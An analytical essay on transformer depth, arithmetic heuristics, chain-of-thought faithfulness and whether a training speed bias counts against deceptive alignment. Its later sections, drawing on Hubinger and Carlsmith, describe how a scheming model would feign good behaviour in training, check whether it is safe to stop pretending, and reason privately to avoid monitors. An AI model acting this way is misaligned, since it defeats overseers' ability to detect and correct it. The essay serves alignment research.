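A pair of neighbouring columns takes the left column's mark, unless that column passes carries on, in which case the pair takes the right column's mark. In the first round, the tens and units together create a carry, and the thousands and hundreds together pass one on. In the second round, these two pairs combine, and the whole block creates a carry, which gives the leading 1. At the same time, the hundreds combine with the tens-and-units pair, which shows that the thousands receive a carry. With the carries added, the 9s in the tens, hundreds and thousands can all become 0 at once.

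Doubling the number of digits adds only one round, so 1,000 digits need ten. An even shallower method uses the fact that a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right creates one and every column in between passes it on. A circuit can check every possible source for every column at once, so its depth stays constant as the number of digits grows, although the number of checks rises from 10 for four digits to 5,050 for 100. Addition is therefore in TC⁰, and multiplication is too, by a more complicated method.

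In principle, attention could carry out this search. For each column of the answer, a head would attend to the nearest column to the right that doesn't pass carries on, and an MLP would determine whether that column creates a carry. The one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues proposed for Gemma and Mistral is the same method with the search limited to one column.

Limited depth alone can't explain why a model would add with heuristics, because a shallow method can add numbers of any length exactly. The neuron studies also used numbers of at most three digits.

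### A task that may need more layers

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) provides a better candidate for a real depth limit. It uses the group A₅, the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron (a regular solid with 20 faces) looking the same. The model reads a sequence of rotations and has to name the single rotation with the same overall effect. Order matters, so counting how often each rotation occurs isn't enough.

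Neighbouring rotations can still combine in pairs, as the carry marks do, so *n* rotations need only about log *n* rounds. But no known method keeps the number of rounds fixed as *n* grows. Such a method would put this task in TC⁰, along with every task in NC¹, the class of tasks that circuits can perform in about log *n* rounds when each operation reads only two bits. Most complexity theorists think NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but this is also unproved.

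He and colleagues trained small transformers to answer without written steps, showing them the correct product after every rotation. A two-layer network could follow a sequence for about 8 rotations, a four-layer one for about 30, and an eight-layer one for about 110. Four layers can't take 30 steps one after another, so the network must have combined rotations in parallel, much as the shortcuts to automata do. The researchers nevertheless describe these figures as the number of sequential steps that one pass can take.

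Other networks do take steps layer by layer. Pan and colleagues describe a small transformer that finds paths in trees. Certain attention heads in it move up one level per layer.

A second group in the same study also has 60 elements, but it can be solved exactly by a shallow, parallel method. Without written steps, the models got only a quarter of the sequences of length 128 right, which is the score of a method that works out the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guesses the rest. The theoretical limit can't explain why the models learned a partial rule instead of the exact method.

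### How writing adds depth

Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers. A result that forms in layer 30 can't return to layer 1 for more processing. If the model writes the result as a token, however, that token enters the next pass at layer 1. A model with 32 layers that writes 500 tokens can therefore send information through up to 16,000 layers in sequence before it answers.

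Merrill and Sabharwal's limit does not apply when a model writes out steps, because their setup doesn't let the model read its own output. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), they proved that a slightly generalised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a transformer can imitate any circuit by writing the value of one operation per token, so *T* tokens are enough for a circuit with *T* operations.

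These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. They also require the written tokens to carry results. He et al. prove that replacing the chain with text that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler, leaves the model no more powerful than a shallow circuit. Their small transformers solved every sequence of rotations up to length 128 when they wrote out each intermediate product. With this working erased, accuracy fell to 1.5–1.9%, about the same as guessing one of 60 rotations.

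Models that wrote fewer products than there were rotations also did no better than guessing. The cause may be that training did not teach them to combine several rotations between one written product and the next. The depth limit is probably not the cause, since a four-layer network could combine about 30 rotations without writing anything.

Written steps are also useful because people can read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems that have high serial depth overall but little of it hidden between readable steps.

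### Whether models use the steps they write

A model might work out its answer first and then write steps to match. He and colleagues tested four open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let each model finish its reasoning, replaced the reasoning with filler and made the model answer at once. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. On the harder problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

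The models evidently depend on the text of their reasoning. He and colleagues also treat the remaining accuracy as the share of the benchmark that the models can solve without serial computation. That doesn't follow, because a forward pass contains some serial steps, and these models had learned to reason in writing rather than answer immediately.

The study's test of large models on rotations has a similar problem. Without written reasoning, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%, even on sequences of four rotations. The depth limit can't explain these failures, because four rotations are far too few for a theorem about long inputs to matter, and the models did just as badly on a group for which counting is enough.

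Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, but one of those sentences already stated the answer, so the model only had to find it. When Qwen3-32B could read only the first half of its reasoning on the 2024 AIME problems, it got 33% right, and that half already stated the answer in 38% of cases. The shuffling result therefore doesn't show whether the order of the steps matters while the model is still working out the answer.

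*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of nine open models to find out when the answer forms. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". Three solved examples in the prompt show the model how to write out the solution. For this problem, "B = 5" comes before "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6".

The researchers trained separate linear probes for each variable, layer and position in the text. Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, the best probes identified the value of B in 50.5% of problems and the value of A in 17.9%. While it was writing, accuracy rose to at least 97% for both. In problems with an extra variable that the answer didn't require, no probe identified that variable's value in more than 44% of cases.

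They then used activation patching to find which parts of the text influence the answer. Replacing the model's internal states at the original problem had almost no effect on the value it wrote for B, but replacing those at its own copy of "B = 2 + 3" changed that value. The 5 that the model later wrote in "A = 1 + 5" depended on the written "B = 5" and hardly at all on "B = 2 + 3", so the model was reading the earlier result rather than calculating it again.

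This is good evidence that the computation happens through the written steps, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its addition, which came after the answer. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads in other models that similarly retrieve the last written result for the next step. Kudo and colleagues' problems are artificial, though, with single-digit values and a prompt that specifies the form of the solution.

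Qwen2.5-7B could often do both sums internally. When the examples in the prompt showed only the final answer, it still got 77.8% of these two-step problems right, compared with 99.5% when it wrote just "B = 5, A = 6". When it wrote the steps, though, it mostly did the second sum only after writing the result of the first.

### How rewarding answers can teach the steps

Many reasoning models learn to write useful steps from a reward that depends only on the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves when this can work on a simple task. The input lists the links of two chains in any order, followed by a starting point on one of them. The model has to name the last point of that chain. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can always do this in a single pass. A single-layer transformer can do it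 by writing down the points along the chain one at a time.

Whether the model learns this method depends on having enough easy examples in training. A simplified calculation assumes that the model moves one point forward with probability 60%, and that any other move leaves it equally likely to finish at the end of either chain. From two steps away, it earns the reward 68% of the time. Raising the probability of a forward move to 61% increases this by about 0.6 percentage points, which is enough for the model to learn from. From 20 steps away, the same change increases the reward rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, which gives the model almost nothing to learn from.

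The proof shows that if a fixed share of the examples start close to the end of their chain, the model learns to move forward almost every time and can then follow chains from starting points it never saw in training. Training time grows only polynomially with chain length. If all the examples start far from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

Training also led the model to take the direct route, although a model that wandered back and forth on the right chain until it reached the end would get the same reward. The proof of this assumes that the model starts out somewhat more likely to move forward than back, and it covers only a one-layer transformer with no MLP and some weights fixed in advance.

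An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary small language model, suggests that the need for easy examples is more general. The researchers trained it on systems of equations and rewarded correct final answers in the required format. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, it solved 52.9% of new problems at that level, compared with 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15 and 91.6% after a mixture from 1 to 10. On a version in which the relevant variables formed a single chain, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions traced the chain back from the question and then calculated forwards. Here, training produced a serial procedure that the model carried out in its written text, not in a single forward pass.

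### Mathematics without written steps

Recent models can do a surprising amount before they write anything. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) asked models to immediately answer 907 fairly easy competition math problems and a set of random calculations with five to seven operations. He also tried adding filler or repeating the problem, as he did in his tests of two-step recall.

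| Model | Competition: plain | Filler | Repeated | Calculations: plain | Filler | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17% | 17% | 17% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 51% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46–47% | 53% | 54% | 53% | 32% | 68% |

Greenblatt assembled new problem sets because Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80% to 90% of the problems in some popular collections, whether easy or hard, which suggests it had memorized the answers. On the new competition problems, it did worse as the difficulty rose, as one would expect if it was calculating. With each problem repeated five times, it solved about half of those it estimated would take a strong high-school student three to four minutes.

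The random calculations are unlikely to have stored answers. One example is

$$(77-(-56))-\big(-65-(((-35\times 23)\,//\,30)\times(-68))\big),$$

where the double slash means division rounded down. The product is −805, the division gives −27, and multiplying by −68 gives 1,836. Subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and the first bracket is 133, so the answer is 2,034. The expression has six operations, and five of them form a chain in which each needs the result of the last. Unordered rules that vote directly on the answer could hardly solve such problems reliably. Greenblatt doesn't report accuracy by length of chain, however, so the models may do much better on expressions with more parallel parts. An answer of several tokens also gives the model more than one pass.

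Greenblatt ruled out that filler helped only because the prompt mentioned extra space. When the prompt mentioned filler but contained none, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% on the competition problems, almost the same as when filler wasn't mentioned. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as numbers. The gain must therefore come from the extra positions, although, as in the recall tests, they can't lengthen the chain of steps. Extra positions can also do harm, since Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on calculations with filler.

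These gains are small compared with the effect of written reasoning, which raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems to 90.6%. The improvement from written reasoning may come partly from the model checking and correcting its mistakes, as well as from greater serial depth.

The improvement since GPT-4 probably doesn't come mainly from deeper networks. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest chain of computation a model can perform without passing through readable text. In models with public weights, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. If the same is true of commercial models, they have learned to do more with a similar number of layers.

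### The dispute over long puzzles

If writing removes the limit on serial depth, a model should be able to follow a simple procedure for as long as it has room to write. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models fail to do this. It tested them on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules: Tower of Hanoi, a checker-jumping game, river crossing and block stacking. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^N-1$ moves.

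On easy versions of the puzzles, models without written reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder versions the reasoning models had an advantage, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed completely. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, but in river crossing it went wrong after about four moves, and it failed even on a puzzle that takes only 11.

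In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) objected that the models had to list every move and ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would require over 300,000 tokens, far more than the limit of 64,000. But ten disks would require only about 10,000, so the limit doesn't explain failures at that size unless the models used most of their tokens on reasoning. Lawsen also objected that river crossing has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three, yet the study counted the models' answers to such puzzles as failures. That is a serious mistake, though it doesn't affect the 11-move puzzle.

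Lawsen also found that models could write a short program to solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. This shows that they know the algorithm, but many textbooks contain that program, and reciting it is easier than carrying out thousands of moves without a mistake.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran two of the puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Given only solvable versions of river crossing, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. In Tower of Hanoi, they still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could produce the solution in smaller portions. The objections therefore explain most of the failures in river crossing, but not those in Tower of Hanoi.

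A sudden drop in accuracy on Tower of Hanoi doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks a procedure for solving it. If a model has a 0.1% chance of getting each move wrong, independently of the others, it will solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Such errors don't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, which may be a habit from training.

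All of these tests used models from 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of them have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results not formalised in Lean could contain errors. Long proofs that pass this check are hard to reconcile with a general collapse of written reasoning, though we can't tell from them how much trial and error the model needed.

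## Does the evidence show a preference for cheap parallel computation?

It is doubtful that the heuristics models use for sums show that training has a speed bias. A speed bias would count against models that spend extra computation on deceiving their trainers, but it is also doubtful that it would make models honest.

### The speed argument

Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, compares models that behave equally well in training for different reasons. An honest model has the goals its trainers intended, while a deceptively aligned model has an unrelated goal, such as getting gold coins in the distant future, and behaves well so that training won't change that goal before the model can pursue it. Because both behave the same in training, which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendencies to find some solutions rather than others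 that fit the data equally well.

Hubinger examines speed bias and simplicity bias, which favours algorithms that take little information to specify in the weights. A deceptive model does well on simplicity because almost any long-term goal will do, whereas an honest model has to specify accurately what its trainers want. The deceptive model does worse on speed because it first has to reason that behaving well now will help it achieve its goal later.

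Hubinger still expects training to produce deceptive models by default, because he thinks a strong speed bias would make models worse. He points to double descent, a pattern in which a network's error on new data peaks at about the size where it can just fit its training data, then falls as the network grows further. The smallest network that fits the data would therefore be one of the worst on new data. But language models do not usually fit their training data exactly, and size is a crude measure of speed, since a wider network does more computation without taking more serial steps.

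His comparison also assumes that training reaches much the same result whatever path it takes. He leans slightly towards this view, partly because small networks can converge on an exact arithmetic algorithm after very long training. Other arithmetic results fit this view less well. In some of Fu and colleagues' addition models, for example, the number representations varied with the optimiser and the random starting point.

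Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives more weight to speed. A deceptive model has to decide to do well in training for the sake of its other goal and keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending. It may also sabotage its trainers' work, which takes further effort to hide. Carlsmith imagines a model with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 serial steps per input, and estimates that a ten-step decision would use about 0.1% of its computation. He guesses that a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters.

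Carlsmith therefore thinks that the disadvantage of extra computation outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though he calls the calculation hazy and suspects that both effects could disappear in the noise of training. The two percentages also measure different things, so comparing them requires deciding how much storage a given amount of computation is worth.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) makes this exchange rate explicit. Suppose that storing a way to recognise the trainers' goal takes *k* bits, and that a deceptive model saves those bits by working the goal out afresh each time, which takes *t* steps. If training treats one step as equivalent to λ bits, it favours the honest model when

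$$\lambda t>k .$$

The post guesses, without a measurement of λ, that storing a fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it, because a search has to consider several candidates. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that many arguments of this kind lack formal proofs and may not apply to neural networks.

Arithmetic could provide the missing evidence. A bag of heuristics needs a lot of storage but few serial steps, so if training favored it over a compact serial procedure, λ might be high.

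### What a bag of heuristics costs

In a dense transformer, which uses all its weights for every token, a bag of heuristics saves no computation. Llama3-8B performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, whether it adds with heuristics, with the Clock algorithm or by guessing. An inactive neuron takes as much computation as an active one. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to improve predictions, so it doesn't directly penalize the number of steps a circuit takes.

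Some critics conclude that speed priors don't apply to neural networks, because training searches over networks with a fixed structure and run time. Defenders reply that the analysis can be restricted to algorithms of a fixed size. But that restriction weakens the case for a speed prior, because a bias towards shorter run times can't favour one of two algorithms that take equally long.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior* acknowledges that networks run for a fixed number of layers and attributes the pressure for speed to developers' choices. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the computation per example can process only half as many examples, and so has a reason to keep models fast. The post recommends starting with little computation per example and adding more only until the model performs well. This limits the computation available to the model but doesn't make the model use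 less than the limit.

A computation also worsens the model's other predictions indirectly, because the neurons and layers it uses are less available for other purposes. But this applies to wide computations as much as to deep ones. A bag of 3,200 neurons may leave less room for other computations than a narrow circuit that spans ten layers.

It is easier to estimate how much storage the heuristics take. Each neuron in Llama3-8B has three vectors of 4,096 weights, so the 3,200 important neurons for one operation have about 39 million weights, or 0.5% of the model. This estimate is high, since the same neurons may also serve tasks other than arithmetic. For any two operations, about 46% of the neurons serve only one of them. Column subtraction fits into a few lines of code, so even with a lower estimate, the bag of heuristics is clearly not a short description of subtraction.

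This is not clear evidence that training trades storage for speed, because serial procedures also take up storage in a transformer. A computer program can store a step once and repeat it in a loop. A standard transformer has separate weights in every layer, so a procedure that repeats a step ten times needs ten copies of it. A preference for solutions that are short to encode in the weights could therefore produce shallow circuits without any bias toward speed.

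### Four explanations for the heuristics

At least four explanations could account for what researchers have found. Training may have a real speed bias. The network may have too few layers for a better method. Simple patterns may reduce the training loss first and leave little pressure to learn anything else. Or the training data may rarely require more than simple patterns. These explanations can be true together, but each makes different predictions:

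| Explanation | Spare layers | Extra depth | Longer training | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed bias | Common, even where a longer method would be more accurate | Mostly unused | Moves the model towards faster methods | Few, even when they would help |
| Hard cap on depth | None on the tasks where the model fails | Repairs failures | Little effect | Repair failures |
| Order of learning | Possible | Little effect alone | May replace simple rules with a general method | Help training find intermediate values |
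| Undemanding data | Common | Little effect without harder data | Little effect without harder data | Help if the training data contain them |

The order in which a model learns rules could matter. For example, if all 1,000 answers from 0 to 999 are equally likely, the loss on the answer is the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.9. A rule that gets the last digit right leaves 100 candidates and a loss of 4.6. A second rule that narrows the answer to a range of 30 numbers leaves three candidates and a loss of 1.1. Together, the two rules remove 84% of the loss, and another partial rule can remove some of the rest, so the model can keep making progress without discovering column addition.

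### How much of their depth models use

Whether models have spare layers is a question researchers can investigate directly. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers added to the internal state. If layer *l* normally adds the vector $\Delta_l$ and adds $\bar\Delta_l$ after an earlier layer is missing, the relative change is

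$$\frac{\lVert\Delta_l-\bar\Delta_l\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_l\rVert}.$$

Skipping a layer in the first half had large effects on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had much smaller effects. The late layers still mattered for predicting the next token, but they seemed to refine the probabilities of candidate tokens more or less independently of one another, a little like a bag of heuristics. Skipping late layers at earlier tokens barely affected how the model processed later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

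To see whether harder problems use more depth, the researchers computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

*d* did not rise on questions that combine more facts or on harder competition mathematics, with 20 examples at each level. It would have risen if later layers did more of the computation on problems with more steps.

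The evidence does not establish Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that the models do not break problems into parts and combine the results. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses any chain of steps at the position where the model gives its answer, which is where most of the calculation was found in the arithmetic studies. Harder mathematics problems also don't necessarily require more serial steps per token.

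Another of their tests has a similar weakness. They replaced the internal state at each token with an uninformative average, layer by layer. In an arithmetic problem, the states at all the number tokens stopped affecting the output at about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that a model working through the steps in order would need the later numbers until later layers. But attention may have copied all the numbers to the last position by then, and the remaining layers could work through the steps there. Feucht and colleagues found something like this in the same model, which adds months in layer 18 and produces the name of the resulting month in layers 22 to 25.

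The evidence for under-used depth is still fairly broad. Csordás and colleagues also tried to predict the internal states of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters from those of one with 1.5 billion. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and reports that models under-use their depth across sizes, training methods and tasks. It also says that measures of effective depth need better validation.

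Late layers may contribute less because the internal state grows as each layer adds to it. A late layer then needs a larger output to change the state's direction. Larger outputs require larger weights, which most training setups discourage through weight decay, a penalty on the size of weights. This effect is unrelated to run time, but it could look like a preference for few serial steps.

Training data and objectives also affect how models use their layers. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on mathematics, all of them used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models had to predict only the answers and not the questions, whose wording is largely unpredictable. Extra training on mathematics mostly did not produce this pattern in a pretrained Llama. This part of the study covered only four examples, but the result suggests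 that the standard design doesn't force a model to be shallow.

They also tested MoEUT, a design in which layers share weights, so the model can repeat a step without storing another copy of its weights. MoEUT used more of its depth than the standard transformer. Sharing weights reduces the storage needed for repetition but doesn't make it run faster, so this result fits a storage explanation better than a speed bias. But MoEUT also differs from a standard transformer in other ways, so weight sharing may not be the only cause.

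### Which explanation fits best

A hard limit on depth explains some failures but not the heuristics in short sums. In experiments by He and colleagues, networks with more layers could follow longer sequences of rotations, as the limit predicts. But exact addition can be done in few layers, and a two-layer network trained by Bai and colleagues learned exact multiplication once its training included intermediate steps. Recent models also solve more problems without writing out steps than GPT-4 did, probably with a similar number of layers.

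The order of learning explains why Bai and colleagues' other model learned the outer digits of the product first and then got stuck on the middle ones. More training doesn't necessarily replace the early rules. The heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B built up until the end of training, and GPT-3 still failed on larger multiplications after prolonged training. Replacement is possible, though, since some small networks switch from memorised sums to an exact algorithm. A speed bias doesn't explain that switch, because looking up a memorised sum is already about as fast as a method can be.

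Of the possible explanations for which method a model learns, its training data has the clearest experimental support. Lin and colleagues trained two 12-layer models that used the same amount of computation per token. The model trained on premises in order learned to calculate in serial steps, while the one trained on premises out of order learned a cruder rule. In Venuto and Venuto's experiments, presenting familiar facts in a new format enabled a model to combine facts that it otherwise couldn't. If a general preference for few serial steps had decided the outcome, these changes to the data should have mattered less.

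The heuristics therefore give little reason to believe in a strong speed bias. Easy data and the early success of simple rules explain most of the findings, and the storage that repeated steps need may explain more. A weak speed bias could exist alongside these causes, and experiments designed to explain arithmetic would probably not detect it.

Researchers could test for a preference for fast, parallel computation with a task that has two solutions, a fast one and a slow one, which agree on all the training data but give different answers to some new inputs. The two solutions would need to take up similar storage and be about equally easy to learn. If networks consistently learned the fast solution, even when they had enough layers for the slow one, that would be much better evidence of the preference than a list of arithmetic neurons.

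### A price on written reasoning

Run time can have a real price when a model writes out its reasoning, because a training process can subtract a small amount for each token:

$$R=A-\lambda L .$$

Here *A* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens and λ is now the penalty per token. If λ is 0.0001, a 50-token passage about whether to deceive the trainers incurs a penalty of 0.005. The passage lowers the expected reward unless it makes a correct answer at least 0.5 percentage points more likely. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022) similarly argues that penalising the computation used in training disfavours deceptive programs.

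Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that, without such a penalty, rewarding correct answers can teach a model to use more serial computation. A general bias against serial steps should have hindered this.

Hubinger distinguishes a limit on the longest computation from pressure to keep the average computation short, and suggests that written reasoning might create that pressure. A model could then answer easy inputs directly, without any deceptive reasoning, but deception might still be the easiest way to do well on hard inputs that require long reasoning anyway. He expects such a model to be deceptive on only some inputs.

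A penalty on text also doesn't apply to reasoning inside the forward pass. If a model can decide to deceive without writing anything, the penalty removes the readable version of that decision but not the decision. Developers would then have less text to monitor and no assurance that the model had become more honest.

### Whether deception needs much reasoning

The speed argument is most convincing if a deceptive model has to work everything out again on each input. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior* contrasts such a model with a faster one that stores the trainers' goal and pursues it directly, unless a check indicates that training is over. The check might look for the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor during training. Compared with an honest model, this faster model needs only the extra check and slightly more storage. The post predicts that training will reject it because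 it is both slower and more complex than the honest model, but the differences are so small that training may be insensitive to them.

Arithmetic heuristics make it more plausible that a deceptive model would store its conclusions rather than derive them again for each input. Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the last digit of 6 + 9 with a lookup feature for that pair, rather than by counting up from 6. If models tend to store useful conclusions, they could also store "behave well during training" as a rule, and the computation needed to first reach that conclusion would be spread over all later inputs. The more weight we give the evidence for lookups, the less reason we have to think that deception takes much computation at run time.

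It's not obvious that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, would store this conclusion, because a forward pass leaves no memory of its reasoning in the weights. However, if the reasoning improves the output, the next update may strengthen whatever produced it, and a direct rule could eventually replace the reasoning. But Carlsmith points out that once the rule produces good behaviour by itself, training may remove the goal that led to it, which would leave a model that behaves well without any hidden purpose.

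Even reasoning that a model repeats on every input may not hurt its performance if the model has spare layers. Suppose a model has 80 layers, a task needs 40 of them in sequence, and the decision to behave well needs ten more before the task can start. The model still has enough layers, and only tasks that need more than 70 suffer. If the decision can run alongside the task, even those may be unaffected. Spare layers therefore weaken the speed argument, though extra reasoning would still compete with the refinement of predictions in late layers.

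A model that pretends to behave well may need more computation to check whether it is safe to stop than to decide to behave well. Carlsmith argues that trainers can set traps and monitor a model closely, so a simple stored rule for when to stop might expose it. Checking more carefully lowers the risk of discovery but takes attention away from the task. The checking is a better reason than the initial decision to expect pretending to require extra computation, but the amount depends on how good the traps are, which the evidence from arithmetic doesn't show.

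### Whether arithmetic is a fair sample

Some sceptics have used arithmetic to argue that a single forward pass can't support deceptive reasoning. Transformers struggle to multiply long numbers in one pass, although training rewards correct products far more directly than it rewards deception. The sceptics think it would be strange if transformers learned deceptive reasoning, which they consider harder and less useful. A common reply is that deciding to deceive takes only about six steps, fewer than multiplying two five-digit numbers, and that models already predict conversations in which people deceive one another.

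The reply is more convincing now than when GPT-4 was the leading example. In Greenblatt's tests, Opus 4.5 immediately answered nearly half of the random calculations with about that many steps, so some current models probably have enough depth for a short inference about their own situation. A fixed number of layers doesn't rule out exact multiplication either. Failures at multiplication mostly show what models haven't learned in training. Training on human text can lead a model to represent deception even if it never deceives anyone.

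Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, treats the ability to reason without visible text as a key risk factor for scheming and uses mathematics as one proxy for it. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a model can work out in private, but it doesn't show whether training favours quick methods or what a model would use its private reasoning for.

Small sums are an unusual sample of how models solve problems, because partial rules can cover almost all of them. Whether to deceive someone depends on what they know, what they might check and what will happen later, and rules about last digits and ranges can't cover those possibilities. A model could therefore use heuristics for sums and something more general for social reasoning, or the other way round.

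### Planning made of heuristics

Some researchers think that the contrast between heuristics and general reasoning is misleading. They suspect that everything a language model does, including planning, consists of simple rules whose outputs feed other rules in later layers. One rule might detect an obstacle, another might suggest an action that has removed similar obstacles, and a third might predict what happens next. A long enough chain of these rules could produce a plan even though no single rule plans. On this view, finding heuristics in a model is not evidence against deception, because deceptive plans could consist of heuristics too.

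The usual objection is that this view could describe any computation, since all computations break down into simple functions. Every computer program runs on logic gates, but that alone doesn't make a chess program a bag of heuristics. To yield predictions, the view would have to limit how the rules combine, for example by specifying how many other rules each one can depend on. Defenders admit that some versions are unfalsifiable, but they hope that models will break down into rules people can understand, a claim researchers could test.

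Experiments with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, show how hard it is to tell whether a model uses a general procedure or a set of heuristics. When GPT-4 writes out its steps, it is especially good at decoding shifts of 13 places, the most common kind in online text, as a rule for familiar cases would predict. But it also decodes short shifts better than their frequency would suggest, as if it moved each letter one place at a time, with some chance of a mistake at each step. Supporters of a general procedure take this as evidence for their view. Supporters of heuristics answer that separate rules for "a to b", "b to c" and so on would produce the same pattern if the model could chain only a limited number of them.

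For deception, how widely a model's rules apply matters more than whether they are called heuristics. A model with separate rules for familiar situations might deceive people in those situations without any long-term aim, and tests covering those situations would have a fair chance of catching it. A model whose rules combine into a general planner could find new ways to deceive, so tests on familiar cases would be much less informative.

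If models consist largely of local rules, this may count against scheming for a reason other than speed. Carlsmith compares two people who stack bricks for a very long time, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he'll eventually get paid. The one who loves it may do better because all his habits and tastes concern bricks. Similarly, a model whose many rules serve the training task directly might outperform one that pursues a distant goal and derives good behaviour from it. Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight, since people who work only for money often do their jobs well.
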